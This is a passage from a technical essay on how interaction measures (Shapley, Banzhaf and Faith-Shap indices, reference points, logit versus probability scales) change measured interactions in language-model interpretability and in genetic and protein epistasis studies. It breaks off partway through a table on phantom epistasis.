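These are the only coefficients that reproduce the function exactly in this coding. If the sum is cut off at any order, the remaining terms are the best least-squares fit of that order when all sets are weighted equally, and adding higher orders never changes the lower coefficients. In the example, only the full set contributes, so every coefficient is 1/8. Multiplying a coefficient by 2^|S| gives the Banzhaf index, which for a pair is 4 × 1/8 = 1/2.

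| Index | Each single input | Each pair | All three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 1/3 | no score |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | no score |
| Walsh–Fourier coefficient | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Every row summarizes the same function. The dividend is 0 because two inputs have no effect without the third. The scores of 1/3 and 1/2 are positive because they average over cases, and the third input is present in some of them. Both answers are correct, but a reader who saw only the pair column could draw opposite conclusions about whether the inputs work in pairs, depending on the row.

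The Faith-Shap score of −1/6 shows why reading one term alone can mislead. The score is negative even though no input in the example ever lowers the output. It offsets the pair scores, which would otherwise make the fit too high when only two inputs are present. Raising the maximum order to 3 would also change each pair's Faith-Shap score from 1/2 to 0, with no change to the model.

### Which backgrounds count

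Apart from the Walsh–Fourier coefficient, which differs from the Banzhaf index only by a constant factor, the indices in the table can all score a pair by the same recipe. Keep each of the other factors independently with probability p, and find the pair's average contrast over the resulting backgrounds. Then average that result over some range of p. Tsai and colleagues bring together the results behind this recipe, which give the following choices for pairs when the maximum order is 2:

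- Harsanyi dividend: p is always 0.
- Banzhaf: p is always 1/2.
- Shapley: every p from 0 to 1 counts equally.
- Shapley–Taylor: p has density 2(1 − p), which favours small backgrounds.
- Faith-Shap: p has density 6p(1 − p), which favours backgrounds of middling size.

In the three-input example, the contrast is 1 when the third input is present and 0 otherwise, so its average is p. The score of a pair is the average of p under each rule, which is 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

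The share of tokens that a researcher keeps in random masks therefore corresponds to allele frequency. In the previous section's haploid example, a variant's average effect equalled the frequency of its partner. Here the pair's average contrast equals the rate at which the third input is kept. The pair scores 0.9 if the researcher keeps 90% of tokens and 0.1 if they keep 10%. The score describes the model's behaviour in the population of prompts that masking at that rate creates.

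*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent description in which a pair's score is a weighted sum of the dividends of all sets that contain the pair. Under the recipe above, the weight of a dividend that needs m factors besides the pair is the average of p^m. The scores therefore agreed at 1/2 only because there were three inputs. If the output needs ten inputs, each pair scores 0.11 by Shapley, 0.055 by Faith-Shap, 0.022 by Shapley–Taylor and 0.004 by Banzhaf.

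The choice of backgrounds can change the sign of a measured interaction as well as its size. Tsai and colleagues imagine 11 people who can work on a task. A team of two or more produces 1 unit per person, minus 0.1 for every pair in it, because some pairs don't cooperate. One person alone produces nothing. The contrast for two people is 1.9 if no one else is there, since together they can start the task. It is −1.1 if one other person is there, because either of the two could start the task with that person. With two or more others it is −0.1, the deduction for the pair. The weights below follow from the formulas.

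| Index (order 2 where it applies) | Weight on no others | Weight on one other | Weight on two or more others | Score of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.90 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 18.2% | 16.4% | 65.5% | 0.10 |
| Shapley interaction | 10.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% | 0.00 |
| Faith-Shap | 4.5% | 8.2% | 87.3% | −0.09 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.2% | 1.8% | 98.0% | −0.11 |

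Tsai and colleagues consider a score near −0.1 the sensible one, and they are right for a manager adding people to an existing team. The score of 1.9 is the relevant one for deciding whether to put two people on a task that nobody has started. The Shapley score of zero is the least informative of the five because large positive and negative contrasts happen to cancel.

The same example shows a weakness of the Shapley–Taylor index. If friction rises to 0.2 per pair, the full team of 11 produces exactly 0. A person alone also produces 0, so the single scores are all 0. Efficiency then requires the pair scores to add up to 0, and by symmetry each of them is 0. Every score is therefore 0, even though every team of two to ten people produces a positive amount.

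### What counts as absent

All these formulas take v(S) as given. To compute it for a language model, a researcher must choose what replaces the missing tokens. This *reference point* is the second choice that every index depends on. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe three options: a vector of zeros, a word outside the vocabulary, and an average over the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), adds random draws from the training data and, for text, a paraphrase. Tsai and colleagues instead deleted words from movie reviews and recorded the probability that BERT assigned to a positive verdict. In one review, "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair had an interaction score of 0.82. For a model's internal components, the reference point is the replacement value used in ablation or patching.

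A made-up sentiment model shows how much this can matter. Suppose it scores "good" and "not bad" at +1, "bad" and "not good" at −1, and both "not" and an empty text at 0. With deletion as the reference point, the contrast for the two words in "not good" is

−1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −2

Now suppose the researcher still deletes "not" but replaces "good" with "bad". The four texts are "not good", "not bad", "good" and "bad", and the contrast is

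−1 − 1 − 1 + (−1) = −4

The interaction has doubled. It returns to −2 if the researcher instead fills the gap with "good" half the time and "bad" the other half.

Resampling also requires deciding whether the new words should depend on the words that remain, which the opening section described as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent. When features are dependent, the index can show an interaction even if the model only adds them. Suppose a model outputs the sum of two features, each +1 or −1 with equal frequency, and the two always match in the data. For an input where both are +1, drawing missing features independently gives average outputs of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the contrast is 0. If a missing feature is instead drawn to fit the known one, either feature alone predicts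 the full output, so the average outputs are 2, 2, 2 and 0 and the contrast is −2. The −2 correctly describes redundancy in the data, even though the model only adds the features.

### A dispute over proteins

In 2024, two groups of protein researchers disagreed over both of these choices and over the output scale. Their data come from experiments in which researchers make versions of a protein with many combinations of amino acids at a few sites and measure how well each version works. Researchers often measure every effect relative to one reference sequence, the *wild type*. Some studies have reported extensive interactions among three or more sites.

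In *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) argue that many such studies may have overestimated epistasis. Their simplest illustration is a protein with two sites, each in state A or B, that works only when both sites have B, so its outputs for AA, AB, BA and BB are 0, 0, 0 and 1. All the effects below describe this protein.

| Reference sequence | Effect of changing site 1 | Effect of changing site 2 | Interaction | Variance explained without the interaction |
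|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0% |
| B, A | 0 | +1 | −1 | 33% |
| B, B | −1 | −1 | +1 | 67% |

To avoid choosing a reference sequence, Park and colleagues use averages, following Fisher. The effect of an amino acid is the mean output of all variants that have it, minus the mean of all variants. The effect of a pair is the mean output of the variants that have both amino acids, minus what the overall mean and the two single effects predict. They add up the effects in each variant to get a score s, then pass the score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

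y = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−s))

Here L and U are the lowest and highest outputs the experiment can measure. The curve accounts for mutations that seem to have no effect because the protein's output is already at one of these limits.

Park and colleagues reanalysed 20 datasets on proteins including antibodies, enzymes and fluorescent proteins, with 32 to 160,000 possible variants per dataset. They tested each model on variants it had not been fitted to. The effects of single amino acids and pairs, together with the sigmoid, explained a median of 96% of the variance, and at least 92% in every dataset. Adding three-way interactions raised the median by only two percentage points. They concluded that the relationship between a protein's sequence and its function is simple.

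The sigmoid raised the median share of variance explained by single effects from 59% to 92%. For models that also included pairs, it raised the median from 87% to 96%. In the most extreme dataset, where 99.9% of the variants sat at the lower limit, it raised the share explained by single effects from 1% to 97%.

#### The reply

Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), who had produced several of the 20 datasets, responded to a preprint of this work in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*. (Angela Phillips is not the Phillips who distinguished three kinds of epistasis.) They agree that subtracting individual measurements from a wild type is very sensitive to noise, but say that most of the original studies instead fitted the coefficients by least squares. They show that, for sites with two states, such a fit gives exactly the same predictions as a fit with averaged effects of the same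 order, however noisy or incomplete the data are.

The two methods differ only in how they code the states. The wild-type method uses 0 and 1, and Dupic and colleagues represent the averaged method with −1 and +1. Simple arithmetic converts either set of coefficients into the other, as Park and colleagues had acknowledged in their preprint. Dupic and colleagues illustrate this with the same four outputs, 0, 0, 0 and 1.

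| Term | Coded 0 and 1 | Coded −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1/4 |
| First site | 0 | 1/4 |
| Second site | 0 | 1/4 |
| Interaction | 1 | 1/4 |

The first coding describes a pure interaction and the second describes two main effects plus an interaction of the same size, but both reproduce all four outputs exactly. Dupic and colleagues conclude that the two groups differ over how to read the coefficients, and that the choice should depend on the biological question. An antibody evolves by single steps from a particular ancestor, so they think effects measured from that ancestor are the relevant ones. In a population that reshuffles its genes through mating, averaged effects are more relevant.

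They also argue that high-order interactions can matter even when they explain little of the variance. In their simulations, three-way interactions had the same total size as the single effects and the pairwise interactions, yet adding them to the model barely improved the fit.

Dupic and colleagues' other main objection is to the sigmoid. In many of the 20 datasets, the recorded trait is the free energy of binding, a measure of how tightly two molecules stick together. They expect the contributions of different mutations to this energy to add up, so they see no physical basis for a curve relating the sum to the measurement. They also warn that a fitted curve can hide real interactions. They simulated a protein with four strong pair interactions and no curve, then fitted only the effects of single mutations. The predictions bent away from the data much as they would if the experiment had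 an upper or lower limit.

#### The answer to the reply

Park and colleagues published their paper later in 2024 without changing its conclusions, and answered the critics separately in *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture* (2024). They accept that the two methods make identical predictions and that the coefficients of one can be converted into those of the other. They deny that this makes the methods equivalent, because fitting changes what the wild-type coefficients mean. A model fitted to the values 0, 0, 0 and 1 without the interaction term gives each site an effect of 0.5 and explains 67% of the variance. Yet neither mutation has any effect by itself in the wild type A, A, so the fitted 0.5 is each mutation's average effect, mislabeled as its effect in the wild type.

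They also call it contradictory to say that high-order interactions are widespread and large but explain little variance. They think this impression comes from combining two biased steps. Fitting only low-order terms attributes to them variance that belongs to interactions, and fitting every order inflates the high-order terms with noise. In one of their simulations, the true five-way interactions were all zero, but the fitted ones were larger than any other term in the model.

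Park and colleagues defend the sigmoid in their reply, arguing that laboratories infer free energy from signals such as fluorescence, which have upper and lower limits. Nine of the 20 datasets record free energy, and in seven of these, many variants fall outside the measurable range. In the data for an antibody called CR9114 binding to one strain of influenza, more than 30% of the roughly 64,000 variants cluster around a binding strength of 9.5 on a logarithmic scale, and none reach 10. Dupic and colleagues had argued that the experiment could measure values above 10 because it had done so for another antibody. Park and colleagues answer that the limit can differ between antibodies.

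They also repeated the simulation with four strong pairwise interactions. A model that included pairs recovered the interactions equally well with or without the sigmoid. A model with only single effects slightly overestimated their importance when it used the sigmoid, so the critics' worry has some basis.

#### Who is right

Dupic and colleagues are right that the two codings give the same predictions under plain least squares. But Park and colleagues used a penalty that shrinks small coefficients, and this can make the codings behave differently. They report that the penalty doesn't explain the simplicity they found. They are also right that a fitted wild-type coefficient may not be the effect of a mutation on the wild type.

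The charge of contradiction goes too far, because an interaction can be large where it occurs and still explain little of the variance. If each site has either state half the time, a single mutation with an effect of 1 produces a variance of 0.25. An effect of 1 that needs five mutations together produces a variance of only 0.03, because just one variant in 32 has all five. This does not settle whether the CR9114 interactions are real. Dupic and colleagues found five-way terms as large as 0.5 and estimated their error at about 0.005. Their model had 6,885 terms for about 64,000 measurements, far fewer than one term per measurement, the case in which noise passes straight into the coefficients. But if the cluster at 9.5 is a ceiling, the model would need high-order terms to reproduce it, and a small random error would not rule out that explanation. The disagreement over these data is mostly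 about whether the ceiling is real.

Interactions can also be important when the model is simple. Metzger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor*, applied the averaged method to 160,000 variants of a protein that switches genes on by binding to DNA. Three-way interactions accounted for only 2% of the variance, but pairwise interactions explained most of the protein's preference for one DNA sequence over another. They also created many more opportunities for a single mutation to switch that preference.

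### What survives a change of index

The value function doesn't depend on the index, and either the dividends or the Walsh–Fourier coefficients of every order are enough to rebuild it. A least-squares model also makes the same predictions in any coding, as long as the data, the weights and the maximum order stay the same. This is why the two groups of protein researchers could agree on how well a model fits and still disagree about epistasis.

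The size, sign and order of a single interaction term can all depend on how the interaction is measured. A pair in the three-input example scores from 0 to 1/2. The interaction between two of the 11 workers is positive or negative depending on how many colleagues are assumed to be present. For the protein with outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1, changing the reference sequence reverses the sign of the interaction, and changing the coding moves part of it into main effects.

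Some conclusions about a pair hold under all five indices in the table of workers. Once the reference point is fixed, each index is an average of the pair's contrasts with no negative weights. If the contrast is positive on every background, the pair's score can't be negative under any of them, and if it is zero on every background, the score is always zero. But a score of zero doesn't mean that every contrast is zero, as the workers' Shapley score shows. The range of contrasts across backgrounds is therefore more informative about a pair than any single average. When each factor has two states, the highest order with a nonzero term is also the same from every reference point, so no recoding can turn the three-input example into a function of pairs.

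Scores that stop at pairs can hide a three-way interaction. Suppose a second function outputs 0 with no inputs, −1/6 with any one, 1/6 with any two and 1 with all three. It has no three-way interaction, but its order-2 Faith-Shap scores are −1/6 for each input and 1/2 for each pair, the same as for the function that needs all three inputs.

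## How the output scale and link function create or remove interactions

The indices in the previous section assume a fixed value function, including its units. A researcher can record a language model's output as a logit, a log-probability or a probability, and this choice alone can create an interaction, remove one or reverse its sign. A curved scale could account for the entire contrast of 0.3 in the opening section.

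Suppose each factor adds a fixed amount to a hidden score s, and a curve h turns the score into the recorded output y:

s = s₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

y = h(s)

Here xᵢ is 1 when factor i is present and 0 when it is absent, and bᵢ is the factor's effect on the score. The curve is a *link function* because it links a sum of effects to the output, though strictly, statisticians use the name for the inverse curve, from the output back to the sum. Geneticists call a single curve that acts on a whole additive score a *global nonlinearity*.

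If xᵢ rises slightly, y changes by h′(s)bᵢ, the slope of the curve times the factor's effect. But the slope depends on s, and s depends on all the other factors. Differentiating again, this time with respect to xⱼ, gives

∂²y / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = h″(s) × bᵢ × bⱼ

The second derivative h″ measures how sharply the curve bends. Wherever the curve bends, every pair of factors that affect the score interacts, even though the system only adds them. Where it bends upward, two factors have a positive interaction if they push the score in the same direction and a negative one if they push it in opposite directions. A downward bend reverses these signs.

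For factors that are either present or absent, the interaction contrast is bᵢbⱼ times a weighted average of h″ over the range of scores that the four cells span. Interactions among k factors depend on the kth derivative of h in the same way. If three factors each double an output that starts at 1, the output is 2 with any one of them, 4 with any two and 8 with all three. Each single factor, each pair and the full set of three then has a Harsanyi dividend of exactly 1, so the system appears to have interactions of every order. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the outputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and every interaction is zero.

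### Two cues on a logistic curve

The curve that matters most for language models is the logistic curve, which turns log-odds into a probability. The *log-odds* of an answer with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is the log-odds. Suppose a model answers yes or no, and each of two cues in the prompt adds 2 to the log-odds of "yes". The results depend on the log-odds when neither cue is present.

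| Baseline log-odds | Probability with neither, one and both cues | Contrast in probability | Contrast in log-probability | Contrast in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 | +0.28 | −0.46 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 | −0.28 | −0.46 | 0 |

The second derivative of the logistic curve is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive when the probability is below one-half and negative when it is above. The same two cues therefore seem to reinforce each other when "yes" starts out unlikely, and to overlap when "yes" and "no" start out equally likely. With a starting logit of −2, the contrast is zero only because the curve's upward bend below one-half and its downward bend above one-half cancel.

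The logarithm of the probability curves downward everywhere, so on that scale two cues that push the same way always look partly redundant. In the first row, a researcher would report synergy in probability and redundancy in log-probability from the same four runs of the model. The log-probability of "no" also has a contrast of −0.46, so the two contrasts cancel in the log-odds, which are the difference between the two log-probabilities.

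A third cue of the same size adds a spurious three-way interaction. From a baseline of −4, the first two cues have a contrast of +0.28 without the third and 0 with it, so the three-way interaction in probability is −0.28. The Shapley interaction index averages the two contrasts and gives the pair a score of 0.14.

Cues with larger effects on the log-odds can make the output probability look like that of a logic gate, even when the effects only add. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an AND gate, in which a component needs two others to be working, and an OR gate, in which either one is enough. Patching in one direction misses the inputs of an AND gate, and patching in the other direction misses those of an OR gate. Suppose each of two cues adds 6 to the log-odds, with no interaction on that scale. From a baseline of −9, the probability is about 0% with neither cue, 5% with one and 95% with both,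 which looks like an AND gate. From a baseline of −3, it is 5%, 95% and nearly 100%, which looks like an OR gate.

### The pattern that one curve leaves

A single curve acts on every factor through the same score, so the interactions it creates follow a pattern. On the recorded scale, factor i has a separate effect of mᵢ = h′(s)bᵢ. Substituting this into the rule above gives

interaction of i and j = λ × mᵢ × mⱼ, where λ = h″(s) / h′(s)²

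The multiplier λ is the same for every pair, so anyone who knows the separate effects and one interaction can predict the rest. The statistician John Tukey based a test of additivity on this proportion. It applies to a table with several rows and columns, such as this one:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The mean is 4, and the rows and columns have effects of −2, 0 and +2. An additive model therefore predicts 0 for the top left corner, 8 for the bottom right and 4 for the other two corners. The actual values are 1, 9, 3 and 3, so the errors are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Each error is a quarter of its row effect times its column effect, so λ is 1/4. With noisy data, we use the test to check whether the estimate of λ is further from zero than chance would explain.

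The estimate can also be used to choose a better scale, by raising every output to the power 1 − λ × mean. Here that power is 0, which by convention means taking the logarithm, and the logarithms of this table are exactly additive.

The test needs more than a two-by-two table, which has only one interaction term and so can't show whether interactions follow the pattern. The proportionality is also only approximate when effects are large. In the logistic example, from a baseline of −2, each cue alone raises the probability by 0.38, yet the contrast is zero. A real interaction between two strong factors can also push λ away from zero, so a nonzero λ is consistent with a curve but doesn't prove there is one.

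Biologists face this ambiguity when a beneficial mutation helps less in organisms that are already fit, a pattern known as diminishing returns. *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* (Diaz-Colunga, Skwara and colleagues, 2023) reviews two explanations. The pattern could come from a single curve that flattens out, or from many separate interactions with no curve. Even a landscape that assigns fitness to genotypes at random shows diminishing returns, because any change to the fittest genotype can only make it worse. The two explanations predict different scatter around the trend, because a curve makes the interactions correlated.

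Five beneficial mutations from a long-running experiment on *E. coli* are evidence against explaining interactions with a single curve. Three help less in fitter bacteria, one shows almost no trend, and one, in the gene *pykF*, helps more. A curve that only flattens would make all five help less in fitter bacteria, and one that only steepens would make all five help more. Diaz-Colunga and colleagues trace the differences to particular pairs of mutations. The *pykF* mutation interacts positively with all four others, while each of the three that help less in fitter bacteria has a strong negative interaction with whichever other mutation has the largest effect.

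### How much of epistasis is scale

In *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, Sailer and Harms (2017) tested whether a nonlinear output scale could explain reported interactions among three or more mutations. They first simulated five mutations with purely additive effects and passed their sum through a gently saturating curve to produce the output. When they fitted a standard interaction model to this output, they found terms up to the fourth order, including an apparent specific interaction among mutations 1, 2, 4 and 5.

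Their correction starts by averaging each mutation's effect over all backgrounds and adding the averages to predict each genotype's output. In a plot of actual against predicted outputs, a global curve appears as a bend and specific interactions appear as scatter around it. They fit a power function to the bend and use it to straighten the data before estimating interactions. In a simulation that contained both a curve and real interactions, the corrected estimates had an R² of 0.93 with the true values, compared with 0.24 without the correction.

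They applied this method to seven published datasets, each covering every combination of a few mutations, and found curved scales in five. In one of these, the curve came from the original researchers' data processing. Those researchers had measured resistance to an antibiotic, ranked the variants, and assigned them fitness values drawn from an exponential distribution. Straightening the curve reduced almost to zero two large pairwise interactions that the original study had identified as important for how the enzyme evolves. It also changed the sign of six of the 27 interaction terms.

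Yet high-order interactions remained in all seven datasets, each of which had at least one significant term of the fourth order or higher. Terms of the third order and above accounted for between 2.2% and 31.0% of the variation, averaging 12.7%. Sailer and Harms say this surprised them, since their study could be seen as an attempt to explain these interactions away.

How convincing this is depends partly on the curve. A power function lacks the floor and ceiling of the sigmoid that Park and colleagues fitted to proteins, so it could leave false interactions in a dataset that has both. Sailer and Harms saw no pattern in the remaining errors, which is some evidence that this did not happen. They point out that a sufficiently complicated polynomial would have the opposite problem, absorbing all the variation as scale and leaving no epistasis, so they recommend the simplest curve that fits the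 data without fitting noise. That is sensible, but it means the boundary between scale and interaction depends partly on the modeller's judgement.

Costantino and colleagues also used power transformations to find that a change of scale could remove about 46% of their interactions with sex, as described in the opening section. This figure may overstate the role of scale, because they tried powers from −1 to 2 and counted an interaction as removable if it lost significance at any one of them. It could also be too low, because some interactions may disappear only under other transformations, and they regard it as a lower bound. In their simulations, no power transformation could remove the interactions that a logistic curve had created.

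Height and testosterone are the two extremes of scale dependence. A variant that makes everyone 1% taller adds 1.75 cm to a man of 175 cm and 1.62 cm to a woman of 162 cm. It therefore interacts with sex when height is measured in centimetres but not in log-centimetres, which fits the result for height in the opening section. The interaction for testosterone largely persists under every power transformation tested, which fits the hormone's different biology in men and women.

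The choice of scale affects which genetic associations are found, as well as the size of an interaction. For height, 97% of the associated places in the genome are the same in the usual units and on the log scale, because the logarithm is nearly straight over the range of adult heights. For testosterone, only 28% are the same. Men account for most of the variance in the usual units, so effects specific to women are hard to see. One such effect, associated with a gene involved in the development of the gonads, is significant only on the log scale.

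#### What "no interaction" means for a disease

For a binary trait, the choice of link function also affects what the absence of an interaction implies. In *Link Functions in Multi-Locus Genetic Models*, David Clayton compares two simple mechanisms. In the first, either of two causes can produce the disease. A person must escape both to stay healthy, so the probabilities of escape multiply, and for a rare disease the risks nearly add. In the second, the disease requires both causes, so the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. When risks are small, the log-odds almost equal the log of the risk, so a logistic regression with no interaction resembles the second mechanism. Clayton calls this model "quite strongly epistatic".

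Suppose everyone has a background risk of 1%, and each of two genetic causes independently gives its carriers a further 4% chance of disease. The risk is then about 5% with one cause and 8.8% with both. The interaction contrast is close to zero in risk, at −0.002, but in log-odds it is −1.03, a large negative interaction even though the two causes act independently. Logistic regression would show no interaction only if the risk with both causes were 21%.

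Clayton makes a similar point about the *probit* model, in which causes add to an underlying liability and disease follows when the total exceeds a threshold. The causes don't interact on the probit scale, but they all act through one mechanism, so he thinks one could equally call it a model of epistasis. Using data on type 1 diabetes, he rejects both the logistic and the probit curves. The best-fitting curve lies between them, and simple addition of risks fits badly.

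### The scales researchers use for language models

The final function in a language model is softmax, which has a known formula, so a researcher can record the output before or after it. Published methods differ in what they record.

Adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so an interaction in a single logit may have no effect on the model's output. The difference between two logits avoids this problem, and it equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a study of activation patching, uses this measure on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. The average difference of about 3.5 means that the right name is about 33 times as probable as the wrong one.

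The logit difference equals the log-odds when there are only two possible answers, but not when there is a whole vocabulary. Suppose a target token and its two rivals all have logits of 0. One cue adds 3 to the first rival's logit, and another cue adds 3 to the second's. Every logit is additive, but the log-odds of the target against both rivals have an interaction contrast of +1.71, because once one rival dominates, raising the other lowers the log-odds by less.

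*SPEX* (2025) introduced the search method used on the trolley problem in the opening section. For generated text, it records the negative log-perplexity of the model's original answer, which is the average log-probability per token and so has the downward bend described above. Suppose two cues each add 4 to a token's log-odds, together raising them from −4 to 4. Removing one cue lowers the token's log-probability by only 0.7, while removing both lowers it by 4, so the contrast is −2.65. A strong negative interaction on this scale could mean that the model treats two phrases as substitutes, or only that the original answer was nearly certain.

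The output scale also affects the measured importance of single components. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched groups of five neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts. It used a ratio to measure how strongly the effects concentrate at the last token of the subject, such as the end of a landmark's name, which earlier work had highlighted. With one method of altering the prompt, the ratio was 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference. With another, it was 1.74 and 0.77. A researcher looking for where the model stores a fact would have much more reason to focus on that token after measuring probability than after measuring logit difference.

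#### Averaging before or after the curve

When a researcher fills in missing inputs with many possible replacements, the value function is an average, and its value also depends on the scale used for averaging. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), which studies models that predict loan defaults, gives a simple example. If the log-odds are 0 for half the replacements and 4 for the other half, their average is 2. Averaging the probabilities and converting the result to log-odds gives 1.05.

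This difference can create an interaction in a model that has none. Suppose each of two inputs adds either 0 or 4 to the log-odds, with equal frequency, and the baseline is −4. When both inputs add 4, averaging in log-odds gives 0 with neither input known, 2 with one known and 4 with both known, so the contrast is 0. Averaging in probability and then converting back to log-odds gives 0, 1.05 and 4, so the contrast is 1.90. Knowing that a method "uses log-odds" is therefore not enough to determine its scores.

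### Prompt cues nearly add in log-odds

In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) provide the best evidence on which scale suits language models. They placed irrelevant material before a question with two possible answers, such as whether the model prefers the number 5 or 7. The material was a list of ten animals, a short story with varying paraphrases, a story with varying typos, or a block of technical metadata. They ran 12,000 random versions of the prompt for each combination of model, material and question, and recorded the log-odds between the two answers.

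They then fitted an additive model with a separate effect for each piece of text in each position. Across 16 models from several developers, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, its R² on held-out prompts ranged from about 0.3 to 0.99, with a median of about 0.75. Errors in estimating the coefficients lower R² as well as interactions do, so a value of 0.75 doesn't mean that interactions account for the other quarter. The animal lists need 2,000 coefficients, one for each of 200 animals in each of ten positions.

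Boix-Adsera and Tessler avoid this problem in an appendix with a smaller experiment. Each of ten positions in the list could hold one of two animals, and they ran all 1,024 possible lists, so they could calculate every Walsh–Fourier coefficient exactly. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, single positions explained 87.3% of the variance in log-odds on average, and adding pairs brought the total to 96.8%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, single positions and pairs together explained 95.2%. The shares continued to shrink at higher orders, and lists of 12 and 14 animals gave similar results.

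Rewording the text around the list in 15 ways shifted the log-odds by a different constant for each wording but barely changed the effects of the animals. The wording and the animals therefore combined nearly additively in log-odds. On the probability scale, shifts like these would have changed the apparent effect of every animal, just as changing the baseline did in the logistic example.

These results support log-odds as a default for weak cues, but the cues are unrelated to the question and to each other, so there is little reason to expect them to interact. Words such as "not" and "good" are a harder test, and the additive fit was already less accurate for lists that repeated an animal. The percentages are also shares of variance in a particular population of prompts, and as the genetics dispute showed, a small interaction variance doesn't establish that the parts work separately.

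### Whether one scale is privileged

Logits are a natural scale for measuring interactions in a transformer, because each logit is a sum of the components' contributions, apart from a normalization step. If two heads write to the residual stream independently, their effects on a logit difference roughly add, while their effects on a probability usually don't. An interaction that appears only in probability can therefore arise from components whose effects on the logits simply add. Heimersheim and Nanda compare several measures and trust logit difference most.

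*Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of competing objectives in Meta's Llama 2, argues for log-odds on similar grounds. Raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires increasing its logit by 9.22, which implies a large change in the model's activations. The probability rises by less than 0.01 and the log-probability by about 0.01, so either scale would make the internal change look negligible.

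Users of the model, though, often care most about the outcome. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 99% to 99.9999% makes little difference to a person asking one question, but it reduces the expected number of errors from 10,000 to one for a company answering a million. In both cases the expected number of errors depends on the probabilities, much as the number of lives saved by removing asbestos depends on differences in risk.

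Social scientists have made a similar case for probabilities. In *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, Gotthardt and Steglich (2026) study how friendships form and end among school students. Their model sums the influences on each choice and converts the sums to probabilities with softmax. Two of these influences are whether the other student already reciprocates the friendship and whether the two students have friends in common. On the probability scale, these influences reinforce each other when a student forms a new friendship and partly substitute for each other when a student keeps an existing one. The model's coefficients, which are in log-odds, don't show this difference.

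The logistic curve can produce the same reversal by itself, since a new friendship starts from a low probability and an existing one from a high probability. The reversal therefore isn't enough to show that students weigh the two influences differently in the two situations. This doesn't make the result wrong, and a programme to help isolated students make friends would need to know that the combined effect of the two influences is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

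Log-probability is also a reasonable scale because language models are trained to minimize log-loss, the negative log-probability of the correct next token. Log-probabilities add up over a passage, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This makes them a natural choice for measuring how much each part of a prompt contributes to a long answer, although cues that are additive in the logits will look redundant on this scale.

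Even a formal definition of interaction requires a choice of scale. Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, defines interactions between causal pathways by whether the function that generates an outcome splits into a sum of separate parts. For a binary outcome, he replaces this function with the probability of the outcome, and he also provides versions for log-risk and log-odds. Two causes whose effects add in log-odds would interact under the probability version but not under the log-odds version.

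The right scale therefore depends on the claim. Logit differences are the better default for claims about how a model combines information internally, while probabilities are better for claims about how often it will fail. Logit differences suit the first kind of claim because they leave out the final conversion to probabilities, which is already known. When the two scales disagree, a researcher can publish all four outputs in the table so that readers can calculate the contrast on either scale.

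#### Removable interactions can still be informative

Costantino and colleagues conclude that surviving every change of scale is neither necessary nor sufficient for an interaction to be biologically informative. For example, the result for height indicates that genetic effects on it generally multiply, a fact about growth that a researcher working only in log-centimetres would miss.

Sailer and Harms describe a case in which the curve has a biological cause. Suppose several mutations speed up an enzyme, but the bacteria's growth levels off once the enzyme is fast enough because another process in the cell becomes the bottleneck. The mutations may affect the enzyme independently yet appear to interact in their effects on growth rate. Fitting a curve removes this interaction, but the bottleneck is real and is a property of the whole cell rather than of any pair of mutations.

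The same can happen inside a neural network, because its MLPs also apply nonlinear functions. If many cues feed one unit whose output levels off, the cues will interact in the logits, and their interactions may all follow the single-curve pattern. A fitted curve would summarize those interactions accurately in a few parameters, but the researcher would still have to find the unit that produces the curve.

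## Interactions produced by data, estimation and masking

A *fitting artifact* is an interaction that comes from the data, the estimator or the masking procedure, unlike a curve, which belongs to the system under study or to the units of its output. Geneticists have closely studied one kind of fitting artifact, the phantom epistasis that imperfect markers can create.

### One hidden cause and two markers

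Most genetic studies measure several hundred thousand *markers*, positions where people commonly differ, rather than whole genomes. They rely on neighbouring variants tending to pass down together, so that a marker often correlates with an unmeasured variant nearby. Geneticists call this correlation *linkage disequilibrium*.

Suppose that one unmeasured variant adds 1 unit to a trait and that nothing else affects the trait. Two nearby markers have no effect, but people who have both are especially likely to carry the variant. The table gives the share of carriers in each group.

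| | Second marker absent | Second marker present |
|---|---|---|
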